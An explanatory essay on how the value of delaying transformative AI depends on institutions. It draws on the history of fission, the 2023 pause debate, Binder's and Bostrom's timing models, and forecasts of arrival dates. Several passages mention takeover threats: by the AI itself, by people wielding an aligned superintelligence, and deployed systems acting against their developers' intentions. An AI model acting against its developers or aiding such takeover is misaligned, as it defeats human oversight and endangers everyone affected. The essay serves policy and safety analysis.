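# Delaying transformative AI: how the effect depends on the institutions in place when it arrives

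## Why would the same delay help in one period and harm in another?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Several companies are trying to build it, and people who fear the result have proposed delaying it, mostly to allow more time for safety research. But by a later date, governments, laws, the leading companies and relations between the great powers will also have changed. The new conditions may be better or worse for handling the technology than today's. The effect of a delay therefore depends partly on when it starts and ends. An accidental delay in physics in the 1930s is an example.

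### The date of nuclear fission

In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and thought it had made new elements heavier than uranium. The group had actually split some of the nuclei, but nobody understood this until December 1938, when Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium, which has little more than half the mass of uranium, in an irradiated sample.

The Rome group had come close to discovering fission. Segrè, one of its members, described in *The Discovery of Nuclear Fission* (1989) how they covered their uranium with thin aluminium foil to block its ordinary radiation. The foil also blocked the fission fragments, which would otherwise have produced large electrical pulses in the detector. In 1934 the chemist Ida Noddack suggested in print that the uranium nucleus might be breaking into big pieces. Researchers at the laboratories in Rome, Berlin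 and Paris knew her article, but none of them followed it up. Segrè thought fission would have been easy to discover in 1935 if anyone had grasped the article's importance.

The physicist Pearson (2015) sketches several conflicting ways those four years might have affected the war. It might have gone nuclear earlier. Fear of nuclear weapons might have prevented it, which would have let the Nazi regime survive. Or the same fear might have started the war sooner, as each side used conventional weapons to try to destroy the other's nuclear installations. Pearson declines to speculate further.

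Some of the physicists did move during the delay. In 1935 Fermi worked in Mussolini's Italy and Lise Meitner, Hahn's long-standing colleague, worked in Berlin. By early 1939 Fermi was in the United States and Meitner was in Sweden, and refugees from the Nazis went on to play a vital part in the American-led bomb project. On that reading, the delay in discovering fission was lucky. But an earlier date could also have been lucky. In Scientific American's *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age*, a novelist argues that a different method of enriching uranium would have given the Americans a bomb in the spring of 1944, and that a quicker end to the war would have spared millions. He changes the date of the weapon but not of the discovery, so the two accounts don't strictly conflict. They show that the effect of changing the date depends greatly on who holds the lead at the time.

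Historians can't settle the matter, because even the first step is uncertain. Segrè could not say whether his group would have understood the pulses if it had seen them, and he had heard that a Swiss team did see them and blamed the equipment. Chemists of the time also expected the elements beyond uranium to behave differently from the way they do, which made the wrong interpretation look right. In a reply to a reader, Pearson (2015), in *Lise Meitner and the discovery of fission*, allowed that Fermi might have ignored Noddack even without that error. The later steps are no more certain. The bomb came six and a half years after the discovery, but wartime fear accounted for much of that speed. The Americans moved from research to production in 1942, when some of their leading scientists believed that Germany might be ahead. A discovery in peacetime might have led to a slower programme, or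 to none for years. Historians also can't compare what happened with what would have happened if fission had been discovered earlier.

### Delay, pause and arrival

A *delay* means that transformative AI arrives later than it otherwise would have, whatever the cause. The cause could be a chance mistake in research, a recession or a treaty. A *pause* is a deliberate, temporary stop to some part of AI development or deployment. *Pacing* means deliberately slowing development without stopping it, as when a regulator asks for longer testing before each release.

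A pause in training can delay AI by less than the length of the pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their largest models for six months. In *Pause For Thought* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander reported the common objection that the companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. If so, they could have complied fully without losing any time.

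Transformative AI may arrive over a period rather than on a single date. Writers in this field often speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work, or of superintelligence (ASI), which far exceeds them. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, describes two routes from AGI to ASI: a swift, radical "hard takeoff" and a slower, more incremental "soft takeoff". Even a fast route may leave time for many separate decisions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a century of change squeezed into a decade, and the problems it discusses include windows of opportunity that close early.

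The *arrival period* is the months or years in which people make the decisive choices about transformative AI, and "arrival date" is shorthand for it. A new agency that opens in the third year of this period may be well staffed but too late to influence what governments and companies settled in the first. A short delay that gets the agency running before the period begins could therefore be worth more than a long delay that only extends the period's final years.

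### Capacity, willingness and accountability

Institutions can improve in one way while getting worse in another, so it isn't enough to ask whether they will be "better" at the later date.

*Institutional capacity* is the ability of governments, companies and international bodies to understand AI, decide on rules for it and enforce them. *Government capacity* is the part of this that lies with states, and consists of staff, expertise, legal powers, money and the ability to carry out decisions. *Willingness to act* is whether the people in charge want to use this capacity. *Accountability* means the checks that stop a capable government or company from using AI for its own ends.

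A government can have the capacity to regulate AI but lack the will. Training the most advanced models takes large numbers of specialised chips, and Alexander, in *Pause For Thought*, thinks regulators could plausibly control the flow of supercomputers within their own borders. He doubts that governments would be willing to enforce limits once chips improve so much that enforcement would have to reach people's laptops. Will can also shift quickly, even while a government's laws and technical staff stay the same. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, says that worry about AI risk peaked in 2023–2024, and that by 2025–2026 the opportunities of AI were driving many political decisions. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies building the technology, so he is involved in the politics he describes.

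The reverse case is a government that wants to act but can't. In the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, states renounced war as an instrument of national policy but created no means of enforcing the commitment. Alexander says the pact probably did some good anyway, which is a fair reason not to treat weak capacity as no capacity.

Germany in 1938 had capacity and will but no accountability. Meitner had helped make one of its nuclear laboratories among the best in the world, but the state drove her out. When Hitler annexed Austria that March, she lost the partial protection of her Austrian citizenship. Segrè recounts that she was soon in danger of arrest and fled in July, five months before her colleagues found the barium.

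This third property is the easiest to overlook in talk of "time for governance". A capable government with nobody to check it may make the arrival of transformative AI more dangerous than a clumsy one would. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists "human takeover", by whoever controls superintelligence, as a challenge separate from takeover by the AI itself. *The free world must prevail*, an essay that urges democracies to stay ahead, warns that authoritarians could use superintelligence for conquest abroad and total control at home. One mechanism, suggested by the AI researcher Quintin Pope, is that AI systems could be more loyal underlings than people are, and that they let a ruler or a corporation turn money and power into intelligence more efficiently. If a ruler needs fewer human officials, fewer people are in a position to refuse an order.

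Some of the powers that would protect people are also ones a tyrant would want. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that if technology may one day give small groups the means to devastate civilisation, pervasive surveillance and global governance would guard against a wide range of such dangers. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* takes up this argument, and Bostrom also recognises the risk of totalitarianism. The strength of his case for surveillance depends on how likely such technologies are, which nobody knows. If governments acquired these powers during a delay, their capacity would grow, but whether the danger fell would depend on what happened to courts, elections and the press over the same years.

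### Transition risk and background risk

Delay affects two kinds of risk differently. *Transition risk* is the probability that the arrival of transformative AI ends in catastrophe. *Background risk* is the yearly probability of catastrophe from other causes before it arrives.

The distinction between "state risks" and "step risks" goes back to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk builds up for as long as one stays in the state. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the pair, gives the example of asteroids. An impact by 2030 is more likely than an impact by 2029 because there is an extra year in which it can happen. If the chance of disaster were, hypothetically, one in a thousand each year, it would add up to about 1 per cent over ten years of waiting. That is a reason to leave a dangerous state soon. A step risk comes from moving into a new state, and its size doesn't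 generally depend on how long the move takes, so there is no presumption for or against postponing it. Whether delay helps depends on the particular step and on how well prepared people are when they take it.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies the contrast to AI and finds that delay could reduce the step risk by giving researchers more time to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It weighs this benefit against the state risk that accumulates in the meantime and the exposure to other hazardous technologies that might arrive first. The risk from those technologies doesn't build up evenly from year to year, so treating background risk as constant is a simplification. But the step risk depends on institutions as well as research. If governments are less competent, more hostile to one another or less answerable to their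 citizens by the time transformative AI arrives, the transition could be more dangerous even if researchers used the extra time well.

Bostrom judged the background risk to be low compared with the step risk from AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, this was a big part of why he thought faster progress in computer hardware, which brings machine intelligence sooner, was probably bad. In a reply included in the summary, Kenzi Amodei argues that because astronomers see an enormous number of stars but no sign of alien civilisations spreading among them, something must usually stop life from getting that far. If that obstacle lies ahead of humanity, it is probably not an AI that takes over and expands through space, since astronomers should be able to see the results of that too. Dangers that come before AI would then deserve more weight. The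 argument depends on contested reasoning about what one can infer from one's own existence. One reader also objected that an AI could destroy a civilisation without then colonising space.

Alexander is much more pessimistic than Bostrom about a world without AI. In *Pause For Thought* he guesses that AI has about a 20 per cent chance of destroying the world, and that if AI never comes, the chance of death or social collapse within a century is more than 50 per cent. A 50 per cent risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.7 per cent a year, and he expects several of the slower problems, such as decaying institutions, to take generations to reach a crisis. He can therefore favour a short, well-designed pause while fearing a permanent one.

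Anyone who gives special weight to people alive now also has a reason to favour speed, because those people may die before advanced technology could save them. Bostrom developed this argument in a 2026 paper on timing.

### From Bostrom's book to the 2023 pause debate

For years after *Superintelligence*, few people who worried about AI wanted to slow it down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) complained that her colleagues had dismissed the idea almost without discussion. She counted as slowing down AI any effort to reduce the general speed of progress, shift work from riskier to safer projects, or halt some kinds of work until there is strong reason to think them safe. She was not certain that anyone should do these things, but she thought the first guess should be a strong "probably" and that the subject deserved serious thought.

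Much of Grace's case was that restraint is common. Governments and scientists have held back human cloning, nuclear energy and a good deal of medical research. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing about 500,000 people a year. The ban shows that governments can stop a valuable technology for decades, but not that they stop the right ones. Grace also recalled how the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues kept nuclear results out of journals in the 1940s to avoid helping Germany. Unlike the accidental delay of the 1930s, this one was deliberate and aimed at a particular government.

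One of the objections Grace collected bears directly on institutions: regulators don't understand advanced AI and so can't regulate it well. Grace noted that this is partly because the technology doesn't exist yet, so everyone is ignorant about it. Waiting alone won't fix that part of regulators' ignorance.

An inventory of 22 variables that circulated in 2023 treated extra time as good for safety research, but marked the effect of extra time for governments to act as "sign unclear". States might take a larger role over time. Coordination between laboratories might get easier, or harder if more of them reached the frontier. A delay would also give others a chance to take the lead in the field, which is a drawback for anyone who thinks the present leaders are better than average.

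That autumn Ben West, of the Center for Effective Altruism, hosted a debate on pausing AI. According to *Pause For Thought*, everyone who took part thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what "pause" meant, whether one was possible, and whether it would make things better or worse. Some of the sharpest disagreements were about institutions. David Manheim wanted time to set up a regulator for frontier models, similar to the US Food and Drug Administration. Nora Belrose expected a pause to turn into a culture war, with safety researchers waiting for government approval and relations worsening between countries that had paused and those that hadn't. Matthew Barnett pointed to temporary moratoria that became permanent. Others disagreed about when to pause, since a pause just before dangerous AI would give researchers better models to study than one years earlier.

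Manheim and Belrose also disagreed about how well treaties have worked. Belrose thought most agreements of this kind fail, and that one strong enough to work would need some degree of global tyranny. Manheim thought most do some good without achieving all their goals, and cited the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals. He later wrote that Belrose had persuaded him that most of the differences between the participants came from their predictions rather than their values.

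## How can the effect of a delay be worked out?

Simple algebra can help show which of the predictions people disagreed about in the 2023 debate matter most. The inputs are estimates of how dangerous the arrival of transformative AI would be today, how quickly that danger is changing, and what the world would lose in each year of waiting.

### Binder's model

A good place to start is a 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calls minimalist. Write *r* for the transition risk and *h* for the yearly background risk. If the launch happens *t* years from now, the chance of a good outcome is

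(1 − r) × e^(−ht)

The first factor is the chance that the launch goes well. The second is the chance that nothing else destroys civilisation first. (The constant *e* is about 2.718, and the factor shrinks by the same proportion every year. With a background risk of 1 per cent a year, it stands at about 0.905 after ten years.)

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the first factor's annual percentage growth is greater than *h*. Suppose *r* is 20 per cent, so that a launch today has an 80 per cent chance of going well, and *h* is 1 per cent. A year's wait takes away 1 per cent of that 80 per cent, or 0.8 percentage points, so the chance of a successful launch has to rise by more than 0.8 points during the year for the wait to be worthwhile.

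The model counts only whether humanity ends up with a good future. The only harm from a year's delay is therefore the risk it adds, and deaths from old age in the meantime don't count. Even a small constant background risk becomes fatal if the wait is long enough. So once waiting no longer makes a launch safer, the best choice in the model is to launch, even if the system will probably kill everyone. Someone who expects background risk to fall towards zero without AI can reject that conclusion.

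### Adding institutions

Suppose technical safety work cuts *r* by a share *a* each year. If *a* is 10 per cent, a risk of 20 per cent falls by 2 percentage points in the first year. Suppose also that institutional change cuts *r* by a further share *b*, which is positive if governments, companies and international relations are getting better at handling AI and negative if they are getting worse. The term *b* is added here and is not in Binder's model or Bostrom's.

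Together the two changes take (a + b) × r off the transition risk each year, and the chance of a successful launch, 1 − r, rises by the same amount. Dividing by 1 − r turns this into proportional growth. A little more waiting therefore helps when

(a + b) × r / (1 − r) > h

The fraction r / (1 − r) is the odds of catastrophe, which are one to four when the risk is 20 per cent.

With *r* = 20 per cent, *a* = 10 per cent and *h* = 1 per cent, the effect of waiting depends on *b*. If institutions stay as they are, *b* is zero and the left side is 10 per cent times a quarter, or 2.5 per cent. This is more than *h*, so waiting helps. If *b* is −6 per cent, the left side is exactly 1 per cent and waiting makes no difference. In that case, technical work lowers the risk by 2 percentage points in the first year and institutional decline raises it by 1.2. The net reduction of 0.8 points just offsets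 the background risk. If institutions decline any faster, waiting does harm.

A delay can do harm even while the transition is getting safer. If *b* is −8 per cent, *r* still falls, from 20 to about 18 per cent over five years. But the chance of a good outcome also falls, from 80 to about 78 per cent, because five years of background risk lower it by more than the safer transition raises it. Someone who favours delay therefore has to show that the world will become better prepared by enough to outweigh the background risk.

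These numbers are only an illustration, but they aren't outlandish. With Alexander's guesses of 20 per cent for *r* and about 0.7 per cent a year for *h*, and the same *a*, waiting stops helping when *b* is about −7 per cent. (His second figure includes social collapse as well as extinction, so it is probably too high for this purpose.)

The threshold moves a lot with *r*. The table keeps *a* at 10 per cent and *h* at 1 per cent.

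| Transition risk *r* | Left side when *b* = 0 | Value of *b* below which waiting does harm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | +9% |
| 10% | 1.1% | −1% |
| 20% | 2.5% | −6% |
| 50% | 10% | −9% |
| 80% | 40% | −9.75% |

Someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent has little to gain from technical work, so they should want to wait only if institutions are improving quickly. Someone who puts it at 10 per cent should not want to wait if institutions are declining even slightly. A pessimist should still want to wait if the decline is much faster, but never if it is faster than *a*, because *r* would then be rising.

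The condition applies only to a small additional delay. As *r* falls, each further year brings a smaller gain, and waiting stops being worthwhile when *r* reaches h / (a + b + h). In the worked example with *b* at zero, this threshold is about 9 per cent, and *r* reaches it after nearly eight years. By then, the chance of a good outcome has risen from 80 to 84 per cent. If *b* is −3 per cent, the best wait is a little under seven years and the chance rises only to about 82 per cent. Delay still helps, but the decline removes more than half of the gain.

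A short delay can also hurt where a longer one would help. Suppose institutional decline cancels all technical progress for three years (*b* = −10 per cent), and then institutions recover and *b* becomes +5 per cent. A three-year delay lowers the chance of a good outcome from 80 to about 78 per cent, but an eleven-year delay raises it to about 84 per cent. A smooth yearly rate can't represent abrupt changes, such as a new government taking office.

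### What the institutional term leaves open

The definition of catastrophe matters. In Binder's model, a launch succeeds if the AI is aligned, even if a dictator launches an aligned superintelligence and uses it to rule forever. A loss of accountability would therefore not affect *b*. For *b* to reflect accountability, *r* has to include takeover by people as well as by AI. Even then, *b* combines capacity, willingness and accountability into one number, though they may be moving in different directions.

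Adding *a* and *b* also treats technical and institutional progress as independent, which they aren't. A method for detecting dangerous behaviour does little good if no company has to use it, and a government that pays for safety research raises *a*. Institutions can change *h* too. If relations between nuclear powers get worse during the wait, that counts against delay twice, because a treaty on AI becomes less likely, which lowers *b*, and a nuclear war becomes more likely, which raises *h*. In the worked example, doubling *h* to 2 per cent raises the threshold for *b* from −6 to −2 per cent.

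The structure of the AI industry could also affect *b*. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that choose between speed and safety. The firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size, but above that size they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. If a delay let enough new companies reach the frontier to exceed that size, *r* could rise with no change in the technology or the law. This result comes from a model, and the critical size in the real industry is unknown.

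The people who decide when to launch may also not use humanity's value of *h*. A government that fears destruction by a rival may act as if its background risk were 5 per cent a year. With *a* at 10 per cent and *b* at zero, it would launch once *r* fell below 33 per cent, whereas at 1 per cent a year it would have waited until *r* fell below 9 per cent. If researchers then published a technique that cut *r* from 40 to 25 per cent, humanity as a whole should still wait, but the frightened government would launch. The technique could then leave the world worse off than if the government had kept waiting.

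Nobody has measured *a* or *b*. For *a*, Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that there is no estimate of how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes. So people can't use the formula to decide whether to delay, but they can use it to work out what their position on delay commits them to believing. Someone who accepts the numbers in the worked example, and opposes a delay because institutions are declining, has to believe that the decline adds more than about 1.2 points a year to the risk of catastrophe.

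### Counting only people now alive

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom addresses a different question from Binder's. He takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of existing people. On this view, waiting does much more harm, because about 170,000 of them die every day. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with a fatal illness who is considering risky surgery.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. Launching therefore increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the risk of failure. This is true for any risk below about 97 per cent.

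The threshold depends heavily on the figure of 1,400 years. Bostrom also considers a gain of only 20 years, from 40 to 60. If those years are no better than the ones people have now, the same arithmetic gives a threshold of 33 per cent. The choice between launching now and never launching also leaves out launching later, which is what most supporters of a pause want.

Bostrom adds that option in a second model. People face a yearly risk of death of 1 in 40 before the launch and 1 in 1,400 after a successful one. The chance that the launch kills everyone falls at a constant rate as safety work advances. Expected life is the years people live before the launch, plus 1,400 years multiplied by the chance of being alive for the launch and the chance that it goes well. The launch date that maximises this is

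t = (1/k) × ln[ p × (m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

where *p* is the risk of launching today, *k* is the rate at which that risk falls, and *m₀* and *m₁* are the two death rates. If the bracket comes to 1 or less, the best date is now.

The best delay is typically under ten years, and it is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. For an initial risk of 50 per cent, the formula gives a delay of about nine years if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year. If it falls by 90 per cent a year, most of the risk is soon gone and the best delay is under two years. If it falls by only 1 per cent a year, waiting reduces the risk too slowly to be worthwhile, and the best choice is to launch at once, with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone.

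Bostrom then varies the assumptions. Giving less weight to distant years tends to favour a later launch, unless life afterwards would be much better than life now. People who are reluctant to gamble with the years they already have should also wait longer. The basic pattern holds under each of these changes. In a later multiphase version, he lets the pace of safety progress vary between stages.

Bostrom's timing model represents safety progress as a single rate, *k*. He says that waiting allows more alignment research "and other precautions", so *k* could include improvements in institutions. But he doesn't separate these from research, and *k* is never negative. The same *k* could describe a world where researchers and regulators both improve and one where researchers improve quickly while governments deteriorate.

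Putting *b* into Binder's model shows how much the moral standpoint matters. In the worked example, the left side of the condition was 2.5 per cent when institutions stayed the same, and the model compared this with a 1 per cent risk of losing civilisation. For people now alive, the comparison is with their risk of dying from any cause, about 2.4 per cent a year after a small allowance for the value of the years lived while waiting. The benefit of delay then almost disappears, and the best wait falls from nearly eight years to less than one. An institutional decline of less than half a per cent a year would be enough to make waiting harmful.

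### Objections to Bostrom's paper

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says the focus on people alive today is very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work helped found the view that the far future matters most. Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself imply any policy. Häggström calls this a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, in which a writer makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Policymakers may remember the surgery and the 97 per cent but forget the disclaimer.

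Häggström also objects that Bostrom measures people's wellbeing and mostly ignores their preferences. He suspects that most people would reject even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom discusses concern for others, but only for people who already exist. He thinks the effects of this concern roughly cancel out, because grandparents would wait for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren would hurry for their grandparents'.

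The paper doesn't mention consent either. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. No institution exists that could ask the world's population and act on the answer, and building one would take time. Häggström would see some value in that time even if it did nothing to reduce *r*.

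Readers made similar points when Bostrom posted the paper online. Several said its moral assumption settled the answer in advance, because gambling on AI is bound to look good if only existing people count and only AI can save them from ageing. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may be one component of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out. He added that governments already spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. One critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction, and pointed to long-term policies on nuclear waste and climate change. The critic is right about that difference, but it doesn't show how much weight future people should get.

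One reader objected that the model's 1,400-year lifespan was arbitrary, and said that a figure of a million years would make immediate launch the best choice in all but extreme cases. In the basic timing model, however, that change only shortens the best wait from 9.4 years to 9.1 when the initial risk is 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. The long lifespan matters a great deal in the choice between launching now and never launching, but much less in the choice of date, because a slightly later launch doesn't forfeit it.

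Other readers asked why Bostrom said so little about ways of saving existing people without superintelligence, such as anti-ageing medicine or preserving the brains of the dead. He agreed that progress on either would lengthen the best delay, but doubted that either would help soon, because research on ageing has moved slowly and few people sign up for preservation.

The objection most relevant to institutions was about near misses. One reader feared that powerful people would align AI to themselves and then dominate everyone else forever. Another replied that there would be no economic reason for servitude once machines do everything better than people, but that cruelty would still be possible. Bostrom's basic model leaves out this outcome because it assumes that a successful launch gives everybody a long and healthy life. Whether a launch would do so depends largely on who is in charge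 and what checks they face. His calculation therefore misses a reason to wait if accountability is getting stronger, or a reason to hurry if it is getting weaker.

### Counting future generations

If future people count as much as present ones, a death from old age during the wait is still a loss, but a tiny one compared with the loss of everyone who might ever live. The main danger of waiting is then that civilisation doesn't survive to make the transition. Bostrom showed in 2003 that on this view even a very long delay can be worthwhile in theory if it lowers the risk of extinction.

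If the background risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year, *r* is 20 per cent, *a* is 10 per cent and institutions are steady, the best wait is about 30 years. This raises the chance of a good outcome from 80 to about 96 per cent. A little more waiting would do harm only if institutions were declining fast enough to cancel nearly all technical progress, with *b* below about −9.6 per cent. The 30-year figure is only illustrative, since neither *a* nor *b* is likely to stay constant for that long.

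Even a modest concern for future people changes the answer considerably. One reader of Bostrom's paper reworked his timing model to assume that existing people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the initial risk is 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, this change increases the wait from about eight months to nearly eleven years and reduces the risk at launch from about 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. The reader admitted that the method is crude, but most people probably do care somewhat about what happens after they die.

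Counting future generations also makes the quality of institutions when AI arrives more important. Someone now alive could suffer under a bad regime for a lifetime. If the regime used AI to make itself permanent, everyone born later would suffer under it too. A person who counts future generations can therefore accept a longer delay, but would also see greater harm if the delay allowed accountability to collapse.

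### Risk from time and risk from progress

Binder treats background risk as constant from year to year and the launch as a one-time risk. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) consider technology as a whole, where the two risks are harder to separate. They distinguish risk that accrues with time from risk that accrues with progress, much as Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. They call the risk from progress "transition risk", which covers every new technology and not just transformative AI.

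Risk that builds up over time is a reason to move faster. Suppose the world has to pass through a dangerous stage of technology to reach a safer one. The total risk depends on the yearly risk and how many years the stage lasts, so going through it twice as fast halves the total. Moving faster may make next year more dangerous and still improve the odds of long-term survival. Stopping for good is the worst option, because the yearly risk never goes away and catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine the world going back to 1924. It might be safer for a while, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

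A temporary halt does much less harm. In one of their simulations, the present risk is 0.1 per cent a year and the chance of long-term survival is about 65 per cent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 points, and on the same figures a ten-year freeze would lower it by roughly as much. In the worked example above, an institutional decline of 6 per cent a year added 1.2 points to the transition risk in one year. Both results rest on invented or very rough inputs, but they suggest that what happens to institutions during a delay could easily matter more than the extra background risk from the delay.

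All this assumes that the later stage is safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect it. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less and staying alive matters more, so they become willing to give up more consumption for safety. Risk may then rise at first and fall later, even if each new technology is more dangerous than the last. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve. The model assumes a planner who always makes this trade-off optimally, given how much the planner values the future. Real governments may fall well short of that, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that sufficiently extreme policy failures could make faster progress more dangerous. Much of the disagreement over *b* is about whether policy will fail.

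They also give a counterexample in which acceleration is disastrous. In it, the yearly risk is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks as (1 + t)^(−2). The factor represents policies and tools that improve over time, however fast technology advances. If technology grows slowly, for example as the square root of 1 + t, the total risk over all time is finite and humanity may survive. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Slowing technology helps in this case because it gives institutions, which keep improving anyway, time to catch up.

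Risk that accrues with progress, like any step risk, gives no such reason to go faster. Delay reduces it only if people never take the dangerous step or learn to take it more safely. In the terms used above, the effect of a delay then depends entirely on *a* and *b*.

Gan applies the distinction to AI, as part of a model of rules for pacing a company. An AI system already in use could act against its developers' intentions in any month, so slowing development lengthens the exposure to this risk at each level of capability. The risk of training a more capable system stays the same, because it depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. During a pause, this second risk stops growing, but the systems already in use remain dangerous. Safety research during the extra months can reduce both risks.

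In a revised version of the growth paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write that the rate of technological growth with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Stagnation isn't safe if risky technologies already exist, since progress can also bring protection against them. But this finding is about technology in general. A delay to transformative AI could let work on vaccines and most other protective technologies continue, though without any help from advanced AI. In the 2024 version, they accepted that choosing between technologies can work better than changing the overall speed. For instance, supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens might well lower the risk from pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

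## How much must be known about when transformative AI will arrive?

The yearly rates in the worked example describe institutions that change gradually. Other changes happen on a single day, called a *boundary date*, such as when a new president takes office or a law enters into force. For these changes, a delay matters only if it moves the arrival of transformative AI across that date. Estimating whether it does requires much less information than determining when AI will arrive.

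### Which arrivals cross the boundary

Call the boundary date *B* and the length of the delay *d*. If AI would have arrived after *B* anyway, the delay doesn't change the side it lands on. If it would have arrived more than *d* years before *B*, it still arrives before *B*. Only an arrival in the last *d* years before the boundary crosses it. The expected change in transition risk is therefore

P(arrival in the *d* years before *B*) × (risk after *B* − risk before *B*)

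A two-year delay, the upper end of the "extra year or two" that Amodei has mentioned, would move the arrival of transformative AI past the US presidential inauguration of 20 January 2029 only if it would otherwise have arrived in the two years before that date. If the transition risk differs by 5 percentage points between the two administrations, a forecaster who puts the probability of arrival in that window at 40 per cent would expect the delay to change the risk by 0.40 × 5, or 2 points. For a forecaster who puts it at 3 per cent, the change is 0.15 points. The length of the delay, the 5-point difference and both probabilities are assumptions. The delay lowers the risk if the later administration is safer and raises it if the earlier one is, and this calculation doesn't show which would be safer.

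In the earlier worked example, waiting two years raises the chance of a good outcome from 80 to about 82 per cent if institutions stay the same. For the first forecaster, a more dangerous administration after the inauguration would cancel that gain, and a safer one would roughly double it. The second forecaster can almost ignore the inauguration when estimating the effect of a delay.

A six-month delay has a much narrower window, from July 2028 to January 2029. A three-year delay has hardly any more effect at this boundary than a two-year one, because nearly all of the extra year in its window had already passed by November 2026, the date of the newest forecasts.

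The two-year delay also pushes arrivals between January 2031 and January 2033 past the 2033 inauguration. Estimating the effect of this shift requires a separate probability of arrival in that window and a separate difference in risk, which may have the opposite sign. The 2033 inauguration is also less certain to bring a new president. Donald Trump can't be elected again, so 2029 should bring one, but whoever wins in 2028 could still be in office after January 2033.

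If transformative AI would otherwise arrive between January 2029 and January 2031, a two-year delay would keep its arrival within the same presidential term. If arrival is equally likely at any point in a term, a two-year delay moves half of all arrivals past an inauguration. So even someone who expects transformative AI in the 2040s should think there is a good chance that delay would change which administration is in office when it arrives. But nobody can say now whether the president of 2045 will handle AI better than the president of 2044, so the expected difference is close to zero. The January 2029 inauguration matters more because people can at least argue about how the administrations before and after it would handle AI.

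### The newest forecasts

Some of the shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 10 November 2026) predicted that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35–65 per cent chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks, would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

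Their main evidence was a report from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that its AI was improving about twice as fast as in the past, though they wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. It also reports that OpenAI research published the same month, with richer data, found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure. The technologist Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that forecasters rely too much on tidy tests. On real research work inside OpenAI, the length of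 task that AI could complete with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly from June to October than the short forecasts imply. Naam used little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic had not released any that was similarly detailed. The findings could therefore all be right, with test scores accelerating at one company while AI's performance on messy everyday research improves more slowly at another. But the shortest forecasts hold only if the acceleration carries over into real research.

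Other forecasters also gave high probabilities to advanced AI arriving in the next year or so. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, gave superintelligence about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year, according to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* (2026), a short Japanese news item. Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2027, meaning AI that can do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thought the AI Futures Project had gone somewhat too far, and put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50 per cent, "but not so far under".

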